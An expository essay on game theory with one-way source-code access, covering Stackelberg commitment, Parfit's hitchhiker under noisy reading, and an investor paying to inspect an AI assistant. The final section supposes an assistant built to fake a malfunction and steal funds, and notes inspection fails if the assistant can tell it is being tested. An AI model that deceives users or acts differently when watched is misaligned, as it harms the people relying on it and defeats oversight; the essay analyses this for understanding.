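# When only one program can read the other: one-way source-code access and the read party as Stackelberg leader

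## What it means for one program to read another

In game theory, one-way source-code access means that two programs act for two owners, and one program can read the other's code before acting while its own code stays hidden. The player whose program does the reading is the *reader*, and the other player is the *read party*. The read party in effect moves first and the reader sees its move, so the read party is a *Stackelberg leader*, a player who fixes a strategy before a second player, the follower, responds to it. This position is a considerable advantage in some games and a disadvantage in others.

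People can rarely show one another how their minds work, so game theory mostly developed without considering that possibility, but software can be made readable by sharing its source code. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two charitable funds that each run on an open-source AI system, perhaps because donors demand transparency or because the funds hope outsiders will find bugs. Most work on such cases lets each program read the other. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study the case where only one program can read the other, and one of their examples is a game small enough to check by hand.

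### A game in four cells

A *game* consists of players, the actions available to each, and a *payoff* for each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how much the player wants that outcome, for whatever reason. A game with two players and two actions each fits in a table. Here the reader chooses the row (U or D, for up and down), the read party chooses the column (L or R), and each cell gives the reader's payoff first.

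| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Kovařík and colleagues call this the commitment game. Suppose first that neither player can read the other and both choose simultaneously.

A player's *best response* is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. The reader's best response to L is D, which gives it 2 where U gives 0. Its best response to R is U, which gives it 1 where D gives 0, so its choice depends on what it expects the read party to do. The read party does better with L whatever the reader does, getting 3 instead of 2 if the reader plays U and 1 instead of 0 if the reader plays D. L is therefore *dominant* and R is *dominated*, and a player who takes the other's choice as given has no reason to play a dominated action.

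The reader can work this out from the table alone. It expects L and plays D, so it gets 2 and the read party gets 1. This pair of actions is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player gains by changing its action alone.

The read party would much prefer the top row, where it gets 2 or 3. It might promise to play R, but if the reader believed the promise and moved to U, the read party could break it and play L, getting 3 instead of 2. The reader can foresee this, so the promise has no effect.

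### Owners who choose programs

Suppose each player submits a program that acts for them. The players' choice of programs is itself a game, called a *program game*, in which the payoffs depend on the actions that the two programs output. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that this lets one analyse the players with ordinary tools such as Nash equilibrium and leave aside the harder question of how a program should reason about another program that reasons about it.

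*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) takes from John von Neumann the idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can open and compare with other files. A program can therefore base its action on the contents of another program's file, which makes it more than a roundabout way of choosing an action. How much this matters depends on which programs can open which files.

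If neither program can read the other, having players submit programs instead of actions changes nothing. A program that learns nothing about its opponent can only play a fixed action or draw one at random, however long its code is. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* by giving each player a "transparency map", which determines what that player's program learns about the other. When both maps reveal nothing, each player is in effect choosing an action in the original game.

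In the oldest version of the idea, each program can read the other. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) traces this version to McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988), who independently found the same program. McAfee wrote it as a formula of recursion theory, and Howard, in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, wrote it in BASIC. The program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects, so two copies of it cooperate in a game where self-interested players ordinarily do not. Tennenholtz later defined a *program equilibrium* as a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. One natural way to read a program is *simulation*, which means running a copy to see what it does. But if two programs each start by simulating the other, neither ever finishes, and much of the literature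 is about ways to avoid this.

One-way access has no such circularity. The read program cannot read its opponent's code, so it is still equivalent to an action or a random draw, as it would be if neither program had access. Only the reader's program can respond to the other program. In the terms of Duclaux and colleagues, one player's map reveals the exact program and the other player's map is blank.

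### Why the read party moves first

The read party's program cannot read the reader's program, so its owner, in choosing it, is choosing a column of the payoff matrix. The reader's program reads the code, works out the column, and plays the row that gives the reader the highest payoff against it. An owner who understands this knows, while still writing the code, how the reader will respond to each possible program, and can choose among programs by the responses they will get.

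In symbols, let *u*(*a*, *b*) be the read party's payoff when the reader plays *a* and the read party plays *b*, and let BR(*b*) be the reader's best response to *b*. Without reading, the read party takes *a* as given and looks for the *b* that makes *u*(*a*, *b*) largest. With reading, it looks for the *b* that makes *u*(BR(*b*), *b*) largest. (If two rows tie for the reader, BR(*b*) is ambiguous and the read party's payoff may depend on which one the reader picks. The commitment game has no ties.)

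The reader responds to a program that plays L with D, which gives the read party 1, and to a program that plays R with U, which gives the read party 2. The read party therefore writes a program that plays R, even though R is a dominated action. The reader then gets 1 and the read party gets 2, the reverse of their payoffs when the program plays L.

A dominated action can be the right one for the read party. Calling R dominated means comparing it with L while holding the row fixed, but here the reader chooses the row in response to the code. The read party still cannot reach the cell worth 3, because no reader who finds L in the code will answer with U. It can, however, now make its earlier promise to play R credible. If the owner merely announced R, it could still play L afterwards, but it cannot do so once the reader has seen code that plays R and nobody can alter that code.

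The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described this structure for firms in *Market Structure and Equilibrium*, first published in German in 1934. A leading firm chooses how much to produce, and its rival sees the quantity and adjusts. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) gives a general method for converting an ordinary two-player game into a game of this kind. The payoffs stay the same, one player commits to a strategy, and the other always chooses a best reply. One-way reading converts the game in the same way, without the players having agreed to take turns. When the leader commits to one definite action, as here, the commitment is called a *pure commitment*.

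### Four conditions

The argument assumes that the reader inspects the read party's code, that this code is the code that actually runs, that the reader best-responds to what it finds, and that the read party knows all this when it chooses its program. In the commitment game, if any of these assumptions fails, the old outcome of 2 and 1 can return.

Reading a program helps only if that program is the one that runs. Suppose the owner can show the reader a program that plays R and then run another that plays L. A reader that trusted the file would play U, and the owner would collect 3. A reader that expects the swap learns nothing from the file, so it chooses from the payoff table alone and plays D. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent and plays any action the player likes. They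 prove that when both players can do this, the definite outcomes that program equilibria can sustain are exactly those of the original game's Nash equilibria in definite actions. Under one-way access the reader can always do this, since nobody sees its code, so if the read party can do it too, reading has no effect. Kovařík and colleagues list as a limitation of their own approach that the other party might hand over fake source code or change the code after sharing it.

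**The reader does read.** In this game it has a reason not to, because it gets 2 when nobody reads but only 1 when it reads and the read party has planned for that. Kovařík and colleagues consider what happens when reading is optional. If reading is free, the old equilibrium remains. The read party expects the reader to play D without looking, so it writes L, and a reader that expects L has nothing to learn from the file. But there is now a second equilibrium, in which the reader looks, the code plays R, and the reader gets 1. The old equilibrium is also fragile, because if there is even a tiny chance that the read party plays R by mistake, looking is strictly better for the reader than playing D blind. A reader that looks can catch the mistake and switch to U. If someone pays the reader a small sum to look, looking is better whatever the code contains, so the reader always looks and the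 old equilibrium disappears. The reader then gets 1 plus the small payment, which is less than the 2 it got when nobody read.

A charge for looking has the opposite effect. A follower that is already sure what the leader has done will not pay to check, and a leader that nobody checks has no reason to keep its commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including textbook versions of Stackelberg's market, a small cost of observing the leader leaves both players with the payoffs they would have had if observation were impossible. The commitment game is more robust, as long as the players can randomise. If looking has a small cost *c*, there is an equilibrium in which the read party writes L with probability *c*/2 and R otherwise, while the reader looks half the time and otherwise plays U without looking. With *c* at 0.1, the read party writes L in one program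 out of twenty and still averages 2, and the reader averages 0.95. The old equilibrium also remains, and the payoffs don't determine which of the two the players should expect.

Reading can also go wrong. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight noise in what the follower sees wipes out the leader's advantage. His example has the same structure as the commitment game. In the version in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy 2016), the leader gets 4 if the players move simultaneously and 5 if it visibly commits to a dominated action, which lowers the follower's payoff by 2. If the follower misreads the leader's action one time in a hundred, certain commitment cannot be an equilibrium. A follower who was certain that the leader had committed would dismiss any sign to the contrary as a misreading, so the leader could safely take its other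 action. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes is the simultaneous-move one.

That conclusion depends on the words "in definite actions". Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the same game always has an equilibrium with randomisation that comes close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. With Turocy's numbers, the leader in that equilibrium makes the commitment 99 per cent of the time when the signal is 99 per cent accurate, and such an equilibrium exists as long as the accuracy is at least 75 per cent. So imperfect reading is less destructive than Bagwell's result suggests. But Bagwell's equilibrium also remains, so the case for commitment under noise needs a reason to expect the players to settle on the equilibrium that is better for the leader.

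**The reader best-responds.** If the reader could bind itself to play D whatever it found in the code, the read party would have no reason to write R, and the reader would keep its payoff of 2. But the threat is empty, because if the code did play R, the reader would get 0 from D and 1 from U. Kovařík and colleagues rule out such threats by assumption and allow only *credible responses*, those that the reader would still choose once it had seen the code. The economist Eric Maskin has credited Stackelberg's model with anticipating subgame perfection, the equilibrium concept that game theorists later built on this requirement. The assumption matters a good deal in games such as Chicken.

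The advantage passes to the read party only when its owner expects the program to be read and writes it accordingly. An owner who doesn't expect this writes L, for the same reasons as in a game without reading. The reader sees L, plays D and gets 2, so reading in secret does not hurt the reader here. The owner need not be certain that the reader will look each time. Kovařík and colleagues name this as a difference between their setting and a Stackelberg game, where the follower always observes the commitment. In their setting, the reader controls how often it looks, and the read party has to choose its program knowing only that frequency.

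### What differs from case to case

Who gains from one-way access depends mostly on the payoffs. In the commitment game, the read party gains at the reader's expense. In a *trust game*, where one player decides whether to rely on another who would profit from betraying it, both can gain. In a guessing game, the read party can only lose. How far the commitment holds depends on the *simulation cost* *c* and the accuracy of the reading.

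The read program may choose its action at random, using a source that the reader cannot predict (*private randomness*). Reading it may then reveal either the exact action it will draw (*exact-action reading*, which Kovařík and colleagues assume) or only the probability of each action (*distribution-only reading*). In the second case, the read party can commit to those probabilities, which is a *mixed commitment*. Von Stengel and Zamir's main result is that a leader who can make a mixed commitment never does worse than in simultaneous play, a guarantee that pure commitment lacks.

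Games also differ in their order of moves. In the commitment game, both programs act after the reading, without seeing the other's action first. But often the reader must act first and rely on the read party to do its part later, as when a driver must decide whether to rescue a stranger who promises to pay once they reach town.

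## Parfit's hitchhiker: being read saves the traveller

In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) told the story with himself as the stranded traveller. His car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and he stops the only other driver there. He cannot pay her then, so he promises her a large reward if she drives him home. But he is "transparent", meaning a blush or his tone of voice gives him away whenever he lies. He is also "never self-denying", meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he would break the promise. The driver can tell that he is lying, and he spends the night in the desert.

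The stakes are higher in later versions. In one by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the traveller is about to die of thirst, the fare is $100 from a cash machine, and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who reads emotions from fleeting facial expressions. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* puts the fare at $1,000 and lets the driver ask follow-up questions, such as whether the traveller is trying to think one thing now while knowing that he will think another in town. These questions make it hard for him to get a ride by fooling himself. Arbital also points out that the driver has an ordinary motive, since she wants to know if she will get her fare, whereas in many puzzles about prediction a mysterious being hands out money for no clear reason.

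### Solving the game

Suppose the traveller values his life at $1,000,000 and the fare is $1,000, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Suppose also that the trip costs the driver $100 in fuel and time, and that both get zero if she leaves him behind. The driver is the reader, so she chooses the row and her payoff comes first.

| | Pay | Keep the money |
|---|---|---|
| **Drive** | 900, 999,000 | −100, 1,000,000 |
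| **Leave** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the driver cannot read the traveller, we can solve the game by *backward induction*, working out the last move first. In town the traveller has $1,000,000 if he keeps the money and $999,000 if he pays, so he keeps it. The driver foresees this. She would lose $100 by driving him and nothing by leaving, so she leaves. Both get zero, although a paid ride would have made both better off. His promise to pay is worthless for the same reason as the read party's promise in the commitment game.

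Now suppose the traveller is a program that the driver can read perfectly before she decides. She gives a ride to a program that will pay, because $900 is better than nothing, and leaves behind one that will keep the money. The program's owner gets $999,000 if it pays and nothing if it doesn't, so he writes one that pays. In the commitment game the reader would prefer not to be able to read the program, but here reading it gains the driver $900, because the only obstacle to a profitable trade was that she couldn't trust the traveller to pay.

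How the gains are split depends on the fare, which the story fixes in advance. If the owner could write any sum into the program, "pay $101" would also get him the ride, because a driver who can only accept or refuse prefers a profit of $1 to none.

### Whether it is rational to pay in town

Philosophers disagree about whether a traveller who has reached town has any reason to hand over the money. According to *causal decision theory*, one should choose the act with the best consequences, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. Nothing the traveller does in town can put him back in the desert, so he should keep his $1,000. According to *evidential decision theory*, one should choose the act one would be happiest to learn one had chosen. The traveller already knows he is safe, so learning that he had paid would only be bad news, and he should again keep the money. A traveller who follows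 either theory, and knows that he does, cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves him to die.

Parfit argues that a traveller who knows he is never self-denying can't solve the problem by deciding in the desert to keep his promise. Such a traveller knows that he won't pay, and nobody can decide to do what he knows he won't do. If he can make the decision, he must have stopped being never self-denying. Parfit concludes that it would be rational for the traveller to make himself trustworthy. But he does not conclude that paying would then be rational, at least on the theory that rational people pursue their own interests. He calls such cases "rational irrationality".

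The philosopher David Gauthier drew the opposite conclusion in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He described a "constrained maximiser", who keeps mutually beneficial agreements with others likely to keep theirs, even when they would gain by breaking one. Others let such people into agreements from which they would exclude a known cheat. Gauthier argued that if it is rational to have this disposition, it is also rational to act on it. His argument doesn't require perfect transparency, only that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing.

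*Reasons and Persons* contains a counterexample to the inference that an act is rational because it comes from a disposition that was rational to acquire. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational even though it makes him act irrationally. A defender of Gauthier could answer that the drugged man isn't deliberating, while a traveller who pays does so with a clear head. Parfit has another example that addresses this reply. Kate, a writer, cares so much about her books that she works herself into exhaustion and depression. She believes that only happiness matters to her interests, and by that standard each bout of overwork is a mistake. But she would be less happy if she cared less, because her work would bore her. She overworks voluntarily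 and in her right mind, so it is hard to see why a beneficial disposition should make every act that flows from it rational.

Parfit also argues that the self-interest theory cannot justify the belief that keeping costly promises is rational, even if it recommends that people acquire that belief. If the theory is true, the belief is false, because the theory counts keeping such promises as irrational. If the theory is false, its recommendation is not evidence for anything. I think this argument is decisive, but it leaves open whether some other theory of rationality is correct.

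In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank offered an explanation that needs no new theory of rationality. Emotions such as guilt make cheating unpleasant, and they show in the face in ways that are hard to fake. If the traveller would feel worse about cheating his rescuer than about losing $1,000, he will prefer to pay once he gets to town. The driver can see this and takes him. Guilt in effect changes the payoffs, so the traveller survives without acting against his preferences. People may well manage this way in practice, but Frank's explanation does not settle what a traveller without a conscience should do.

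Yudkowsky and Soares propose *functional decision theory* for that traveller. He should treat his choice as the output of a decision procedure and ask which output leads to the best results, counting all the procedure's effects, including those on anyone who predicts it. The driver's decision in the desert depended on what his procedure would output in town. If that output were to keep the money, she would almost certainly have left him in the desert, so he pays.

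Yudkowsky and Soares support this with a puzzle of the same structure, the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and $1,000,000 in another only if she predicts that the player, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. Most people think a player who sees two full boxes should take both, yet many of the same people think the hitchhiker should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people answer differently because one story involves visible cash and the other a debt to somebody who saved your life. They would give up the $1,000 in both cases. They argue mainly that players who do so end up richer, and that even causal and evidential reasoners would bind themselves to do it if they had advance notice.

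Some causal decision theorists accept that last point and don't mind it. Yudkowsky and Soares name Burgess and Joyce, who hold that it can be rational to bind oneself beforehand and also rational to take the money if one has failed to do so. Comparing results does not refute them, because the outcome depends on when one compares the travellers. Payers do far better among all those stranded in the desert, but among those who have reached town, the ones who keep their money are $1,000 ahead. Such travellers do occasionally reach town in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, because the driver reads with only 99 per cent accuracy.

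Functional decision theory also has a technical gap, which its authors call its main drawback. Logic determines what a fixed procedure outputs on a given input, just as it determines the result of a sum. Asking what would have happened if the procedure had output something else therefore means reasoning from an impossibility, and nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to do that.

### Choosing a program instead of an act

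An owner who submits a program avoids most of this argument. He chooses the program before the driver reads it, and his choice causes what she sees, so a causal decision theorist would also submit one that pays. Parfit would agree, since he thinks it rational to make oneself trustworthy. The two sides disagree only about whether it is rational to pay after reaching town, and by then the owner has no choice left to make.

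*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes the players in terms that also suit programs well. The traveller's decision function is an input to the driver's, and this one-way access makes their choices correlated even if the two functions have nothing in common.

A programmer can bind a program by editing a line, but people find it harder to bind themselves. Parfit supposes that to become trustworthy we might have to change our beliefs about what is rational, perhaps with the help of hypnotists, who would also have to make us forget the visit so that the new belief could survive. Parfit also saw that a selfish person might do better by seeming trustworthy and cheating in secret. He set this aside by assuming transparency, which he thought cheap and accurate lie detectors might make more common. A program's owner could cheat in a similar way by showing the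 driver "pay" and running "keep", or by keeping a remote control that can stop the payment in town. If the driver suspects either trick, the traveller again can't convince him that he will be paid.

The philosophical dispute returns when the owner submits a program that reasons for itself. Suppose the program uses causal decision theory to decide what to do at each step. A driver who runs a copy of it up to the moment of arrival will see it keep the money, and she will leave it in the desert. An owner who foresees this can add a special rule, but an owner who can't list every such encounter needs a program that pays in cases nobody thought of. Yudkowsky and Soares raise a related objection, that binding oneself case by case takes foresight and can use up resources. This seems to me the best practical argument for their theory. But it concerns what kind of reasoner to build, so one can accept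 it and still agree with Parfit about the act in town.

### A driver who sometimes misreads

According to Arbital, the problem matters even if the driver is fallible. Suppose that she reads each traveller correctly with probability *p*, whether or not he is a payer, and that she drives everyone she reads as a payer and leaves everyone else.

Write *L* for the value of the traveller's life and *f* for the fare. A program that pays gets a ride when she reads it correctly, so it is worth *p*(*L* − *f*) on average. A program that keeps the money gets a ride only when she misreads it, so it is worth (1 − *p*)*L*. Paying is at least as good when

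*p*(*L* − *f*) ≥ (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to *p* ≥ *L* / (2*L* − *f*).

With a life worth $1,000,000 and a fare of $1,000, the threshold is 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about 0.50025, so the driver only has to predict slightly better than a coin toss. At that accuracy, a payer's chance of rescue is higher than a non-payer's by only about one in two thousand. That extra chance is worth about $500 to the traveller, which equals his expected payment, since he has about an even chance of having to pay the $1,000.

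Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, derive a general threshold for games in which each player has two actions and one player predicts the other and acts on the prediction. Putting the hitchhiker's payoffs into their formula gives the same result. The threshold is this low because the fare is tiny compared with a life. In Parfit's original story, the traveller loses only a night. If avoiding that night were worth $1,500 to him and the reward were $1,000, the driver would have to be right at least 75 per cent of the time.

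### A driver who thinks about her own errors

If every traveller carries "pay", the mechanical driver makes a mistake whenever she leaves someone behind, because she has misread the face of a traveller who would have paid. With 99 per cent accuracy she earns an average of $891 per traveller, and she would earn $900 by driving everyone. A driver as selfish and clever as the one in Arbital's story would notice this and ignore the reading. But then a program that keeps the money also gets a ride and saves the fare, so every owner would rather write "keep", and if they all do, she should drive nobody.

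This is Bagwell's objection to commitment under noise, applied to Parfit's hitchhiker. Even if the driver's reading is 99.99 per cent accurate, no equilibrium exists in which every traveller is certain to pay and the driver best-responds. The problem is hidden in the philosophers' versions because they give the driver a real error rate and then have her obey the reading anyway.

The hitchhiker game also has an equilibrium of the kind van Damme and Hurkens used to answer Bagwell, in which the leader randomises and usually commits. Turocy notes that Bagwell had already mentioned it. Suppose a share *q* of travellers carry the program "pay" and the rest carry "keep". Alternatively, each owner could draw his program at random before the driver looks, with probability *q* of "pay". The driver takes everyone she reads as a payer and a share *r* of those she reads as non-payers.

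For her to be willing to take some of them and leave others, she must be indifferent about them. She gains $900 from a payer and loses $100 on a non-payer, so she breaks even when one in ten pays. The people who read as non-payers consist of payers she has misread, *q*(1 − *p*) of all travellers, and real non-payers, (1 − *q*)*p* of all travellers. Real non-payers must be nine times as numerous:

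(1 − *q*)*p* = 9*q*(1 − *p*), which gives *q* = *p* / (9 − 8*p*).

At *p* = 0.9 this is 0.9 / 1.8, so half the travellers carry "pay". At *p* = 0.99 it is 0.99 / 1.08, so about 92 per cent do.

The travellers must be indifferent as well, or they would all carry the same program. That requires

(*L* − *f*)[*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*] = *L*[(1 − *p*) + *pr*].

At *p* = 0.9 the solution is *r* = 799,100 / 800,100, or 0.99875, so the driver leaves behind about one in 800 of the people she believes are probable cheats. A payer has a one in ten chance of looking like a cheat, so his risk of being left to die is about one in 8,000. A real cheat's risk is about nine in 8,000. The difference is about one in 1,000, which is worth about $1,000 to a traveller who values rescue at $1,000,000, and this equals the fare.

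The table gives the equilibrium at several levels of accuracy, with average payoffs rounded to the nearest dollar. In the last row, no traveller carries "keep" (not paying), and any who did would have no chance of a ride.

| Accuracy of reading | Travellers who carry "pay" | Apparent non-payers she drives | Driver's average payoff | Traveller's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14% | 99.5% | $43 | $997,006 |
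| 75% | 25% | 99.8% | $150 | $998,501 |
| 90% | 50% | 99.9% | $400 | $998,875 |
| 99% | 92% | 99.9% | $817 | $998,990 |
| 100% | 100% | none | $900 | $999,000 |

The driver bears most of the cost of reading the traveller inaccurately. At 90 per cent accuracy, noise costs the traveller $125 on average and the driver $500, more than half of what she would earn with perfect reading. Being readable still saves the traveller, but when the reading is poor, most of the people it saves then don't pay.

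This equilibrium exists whenever *p* is at least *L* / (2*L* − *f*), the same threshold as for the mechanical driver. Below that threshold, no value of *r* between 0 and 1 makes the travellers indifferent. The corresponding formula for Turocy's version of Bagwell's game gives the 75 per cent that he found by computer.

This case is worth calculating directly because a general theorem doesn't cover it. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that small noise always leaves at least one noiseless outcome approximately intact, but only for payoffs without special coincidences. The hitchhiker's payoffs have such a coincidence, because he gets zero if the driver leaves him, whatever his program was going to do. The outcome with perfect reading still survives small noise here, since the share of payers approaches 100 per cent as *p*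 approaches 1.

### The equilibrium in which nobody gets a ride

The other possibility is that all travellers carry "keep" and the driver leaves everyone. Nobody can then gain by changing alone. A traveller who switched to "pay" would usually look like a payer, but a driver who is certain that there are no payers would take this for a misreading. At 90 per cent accuracy, the outcome survives even if up to one in 82 travellers carries "pay", because a traveller who looks like a payer still has at most a ten per cent chance of being one.

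Van Damme and Hurkens also gave a reason to expect the better equilibrium. They combined two existing theories of how players select among equilibria, and in Bagwell's game the combined theory selects the equilibrium with frequent commitment. This is some support, but only for readers who accept the two theories.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, challenge the assumption behind the objection. Bagwell's argument needs a follower who is certain of the leader's move before seeing anything. Real followers are rarely that certain, so they have a reason to look, and that gives leaders a reason to commit. In the paper's main example, the follower sees the leader's move perfectly with some known probability and otherwise sees nothing, and commitment to a definite action is an equilibrium if that probability is at least three quarters.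 In the desert, the same arrangement needs only one driver in a thousand who can read faces perfectly. The other drivers expect travellers to pay, so they pick everyone up, and a traveller who plans to cheat runs a one in a thousand risk of death to save $1,000.

Their argument is weaker when every driver makes errors. Suppose readings are 99 per cent accurate, and one traveller in a hundred never pays while the rest do. Someone read as a non-payer is then as likely as not to be a payer, and the driver should still take him. She has reason to leave him behind only if at least one traveller in twelve never pays. A slight doubt about travellers is therefore not enough reason for her to act on a slightly unreliable reading.

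In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had students in Berlin play a game much like Bagwell's for small sums of money, with a new partner in every round. Followers learned the leader's choice with 100, 99 or 90 per cent accuracy. At 99 per cent, 13 of the 20 leaders committed in the first round and 19 did in the fifth. At 90 per cent, only 7 of 20 committed in the first round, which is roughly what Bagwell would predict, but 14 did by the fifth. In a longer session at 90 per cent, 3 of 11 leaders committed in the first round and 9 did in each of the last three. Oddly, when followers saw the choice perfectly, the number of leaders who committed rose only from 15 of 20 to 17 and then fell to 14. Huck and Müller suspected that some of these leaders were bored.

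The followers mostly trusted the signal. In the noisy games, they disregarded a signal of commitment in only 16 of 212 cases, and the leaders learned to rely on that trust. The experiment is small, and too few followers saw a false sign of non-commitment to test whether they randomised as the equilibrium requires. Still, it counts against the prediction that noise destroys commitment among experienced players.

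Drivers who take readings at face value would matter even more in the desert, because travellers have so much to lose. Suppose that reading is 90 per cent accurate and that slightly more than one driver in 800 follows it mechanically, while the others take everyone. The added risk from cheating then outweighs what a traveller would save by not paying, so every traveller strictly prefers "pay", and the calculating drivers are right to take them all. The equilibrium in which nobody gets a ride also disappears, because only the mechanical drivers might rescue a traveller there, and they are more likely to take one who will pay.

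A calculating driver would gain if she could bind herself in the same way. If travellers knew that she would leave behind even one in 500 of those she reads as non-payers, they would all carry "pay", and she would earn almost $900 instead of $400. But once a traveller stands in front of her, she would rather take him, and under one-way access he cannot read her program to check whether she has bound herself.

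## An investor who can pay to inspect an AI assistant

The driver in the desert could read a face for free, but somebody has to pay for the work of reading software. In the main example of Kovařík and colleagues, Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If Bobble has programmed the assistant to cooperate, it earns a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble may have programmed it to fake a malfunction and steal the whole $150,000. Alice can also decline the offer and leave her money in the bank.

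To win Alice over, Bobble shares part of the assistant's source code. For $7,000 she can hire a programmer to run the assistant in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and find out whether it will cooperate or defect. This is exact-action reading, so the test reveals the action the assistant will later take with her money. The test works only if the assistant can't tell it is being tested, or can't act on that knowledge.

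The only sensible way for Alice to use the result is to trust an assistant that cooperates and walk out on one that defects, so inspecting adds a third row to the table. Alice is the reader, her payoff is listed first, and all payoffs are in thousands of dollars.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Inspect** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

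Without the third row, Alice walks out, because the assistant, Bobble, prefers to defect if she might trust it. She would trust it without inspecting it only if the chance of it defecting were 20 per cent or less.

### Why Alice can't inspect every time

If Alice always inspects, Bobble does best to cooperate, which gives it 25 instead of 0, and Alice gets 18. But if she is sure that the assistant is honest, she can skip the inspection and get 25. If Bobble expects her to do that, it does best to defect and take 150. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) find the same temptation in a similar game where inspection costs only $2,000.

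This is a version of Bagwell's problem, and as in the desert, the way out is for both sides to be somewhat unpredictable.

### The equilibrium, line by line

Suppose Bobble supplies a defecting assistant with probability *x*, and Alice inspects with probability *s* and otherwise trusts blindly.

Alice will mix only if both options pay her the same on average. Blind trust gives her

25(1 − *x*) − 100*x* = 25 − 125*x*,

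and inspection gives her

18(1 − *x*) − 7*x* = 18 − 25*x*.

These are equal when 100*x* = 7, so Bobble defects with probability 7/100. Alice then averages 25 − 8.75 = 16.25, which is better than walking out.

Bobble must also be indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating gives it 25 whether or not Alice inspects. Defecting gives it 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she inspects, or 150(1 − *s*) on average. The two payoffs are equal when 1 − *s* = 1/6, so Alice inspects with probability 5/6, and Bobble averages 25.

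Both do much better than the zero they get without inspection. Theft occurs only when the assistant defects and Alice hasn't inspected it, in about 1.2 per cent of cases. In another 5.8 per cent, she catches a defecting assistant and doesn't invest. In the remaining 93 per cent or so, she invests and the assistant cooperates.

Bobble earns exactly what it would earn if it were always honest and Alice always trusted it. Alice earns 8.75 less than she would in that case. The programmer's fees account for 5.83 of the difference, and thefts and missed deals account for about 1.46 each.

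She would do better if she could commit to inspecting slightly more often. If Bobble knew that she inspected 84 times in 100, it would get 24 from defecting and 25 from cooperating, so it would always cooperate and she would average 19.12. But like the calculating driver in the desert, she cannot show that she has committed herself.

### Other prices, and the deal that never happens

If inspection costs *c* instead of 7, the same steps give a defection probability of *c*/100 and an average payoff for Alice of 25 − 1.25*c*. Her payoff reaches zero at *c* = 20. Above that, she would rather walk out, so the equilibrium with trade disappears. Kovařík and colleagues give the same range in their list of the game's equilibria.

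A second equilibrium exists at every inspection price, including zero. Bobble defects, and Alice expects this, so she walks out without inspecting, because hiring a programmer would only confirm what she already believes. Bobble gains nothing by becoming honest alone, since Alice won't check.

A cheaper inspection makes it easier for Alice and Bobble to escape from mutual suspicion, although it doesn't guarantee it. If Alice thinks that Bobble cooperates with probability *y*, inspecting is worth 25*y* − *c* to her, so she won't inspect if *y* is at most *c*/25. At a price of 7, she must think there is more than a 28 per cent chance that Bobble will cooperate before she will pay. At a price of 1, the threshold is only 4 per cent. Once Bobble expects her to inspect, it has a reason to cooperate.

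### What an inspection is worth

Kovařík and colleagues define the *value of information* of reading as the amount that the reader would gain, before paying for it, from learning the other player's action in advance. Let *v*(*a*, *b*) be the reader's payoff, and let π(*b*) be the probability that the read party plays *b*. Then the value of information is

V(π) = Σ π(*b*) max *v*(*a*, *b*) − max Σ π(*b*) *v*(*a*, *b*),

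where both sums run over the read party's actions *b* and both maxima over the reader's actions *a*. In the first term, the reader picks the best reply to each action separately. In the second, she has to pick one reply and use it against all of them.

For Alice, the value depends on how likely she thinks a defection is:

| Chance of defection | Best payoff without inspecting | Payoff if inspection were free | Value of information |
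|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 7% | 16.25 | 23.25 | 7 |
| 20% | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 72% | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value of inspection is highest at 20 per cent, where Alice is indifferent between trusting Bobble and walking out. It is never more than 20, so nobody inspects at a higher price. The value equals a price of 7 at two points, the equilibrium with trade and the edge of the equilibrium without trade. At that edge, inspection would be worthwhile if Alice had a slightly better opinion of Bobble.

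In every game of this kind in which the reader sometimes reads and sometimes doesn't, the read party's behaviour must make reading worth exactly its price, *c*. If reading were worth less than that, she would never do it, and if it were worth more, she would always do it.

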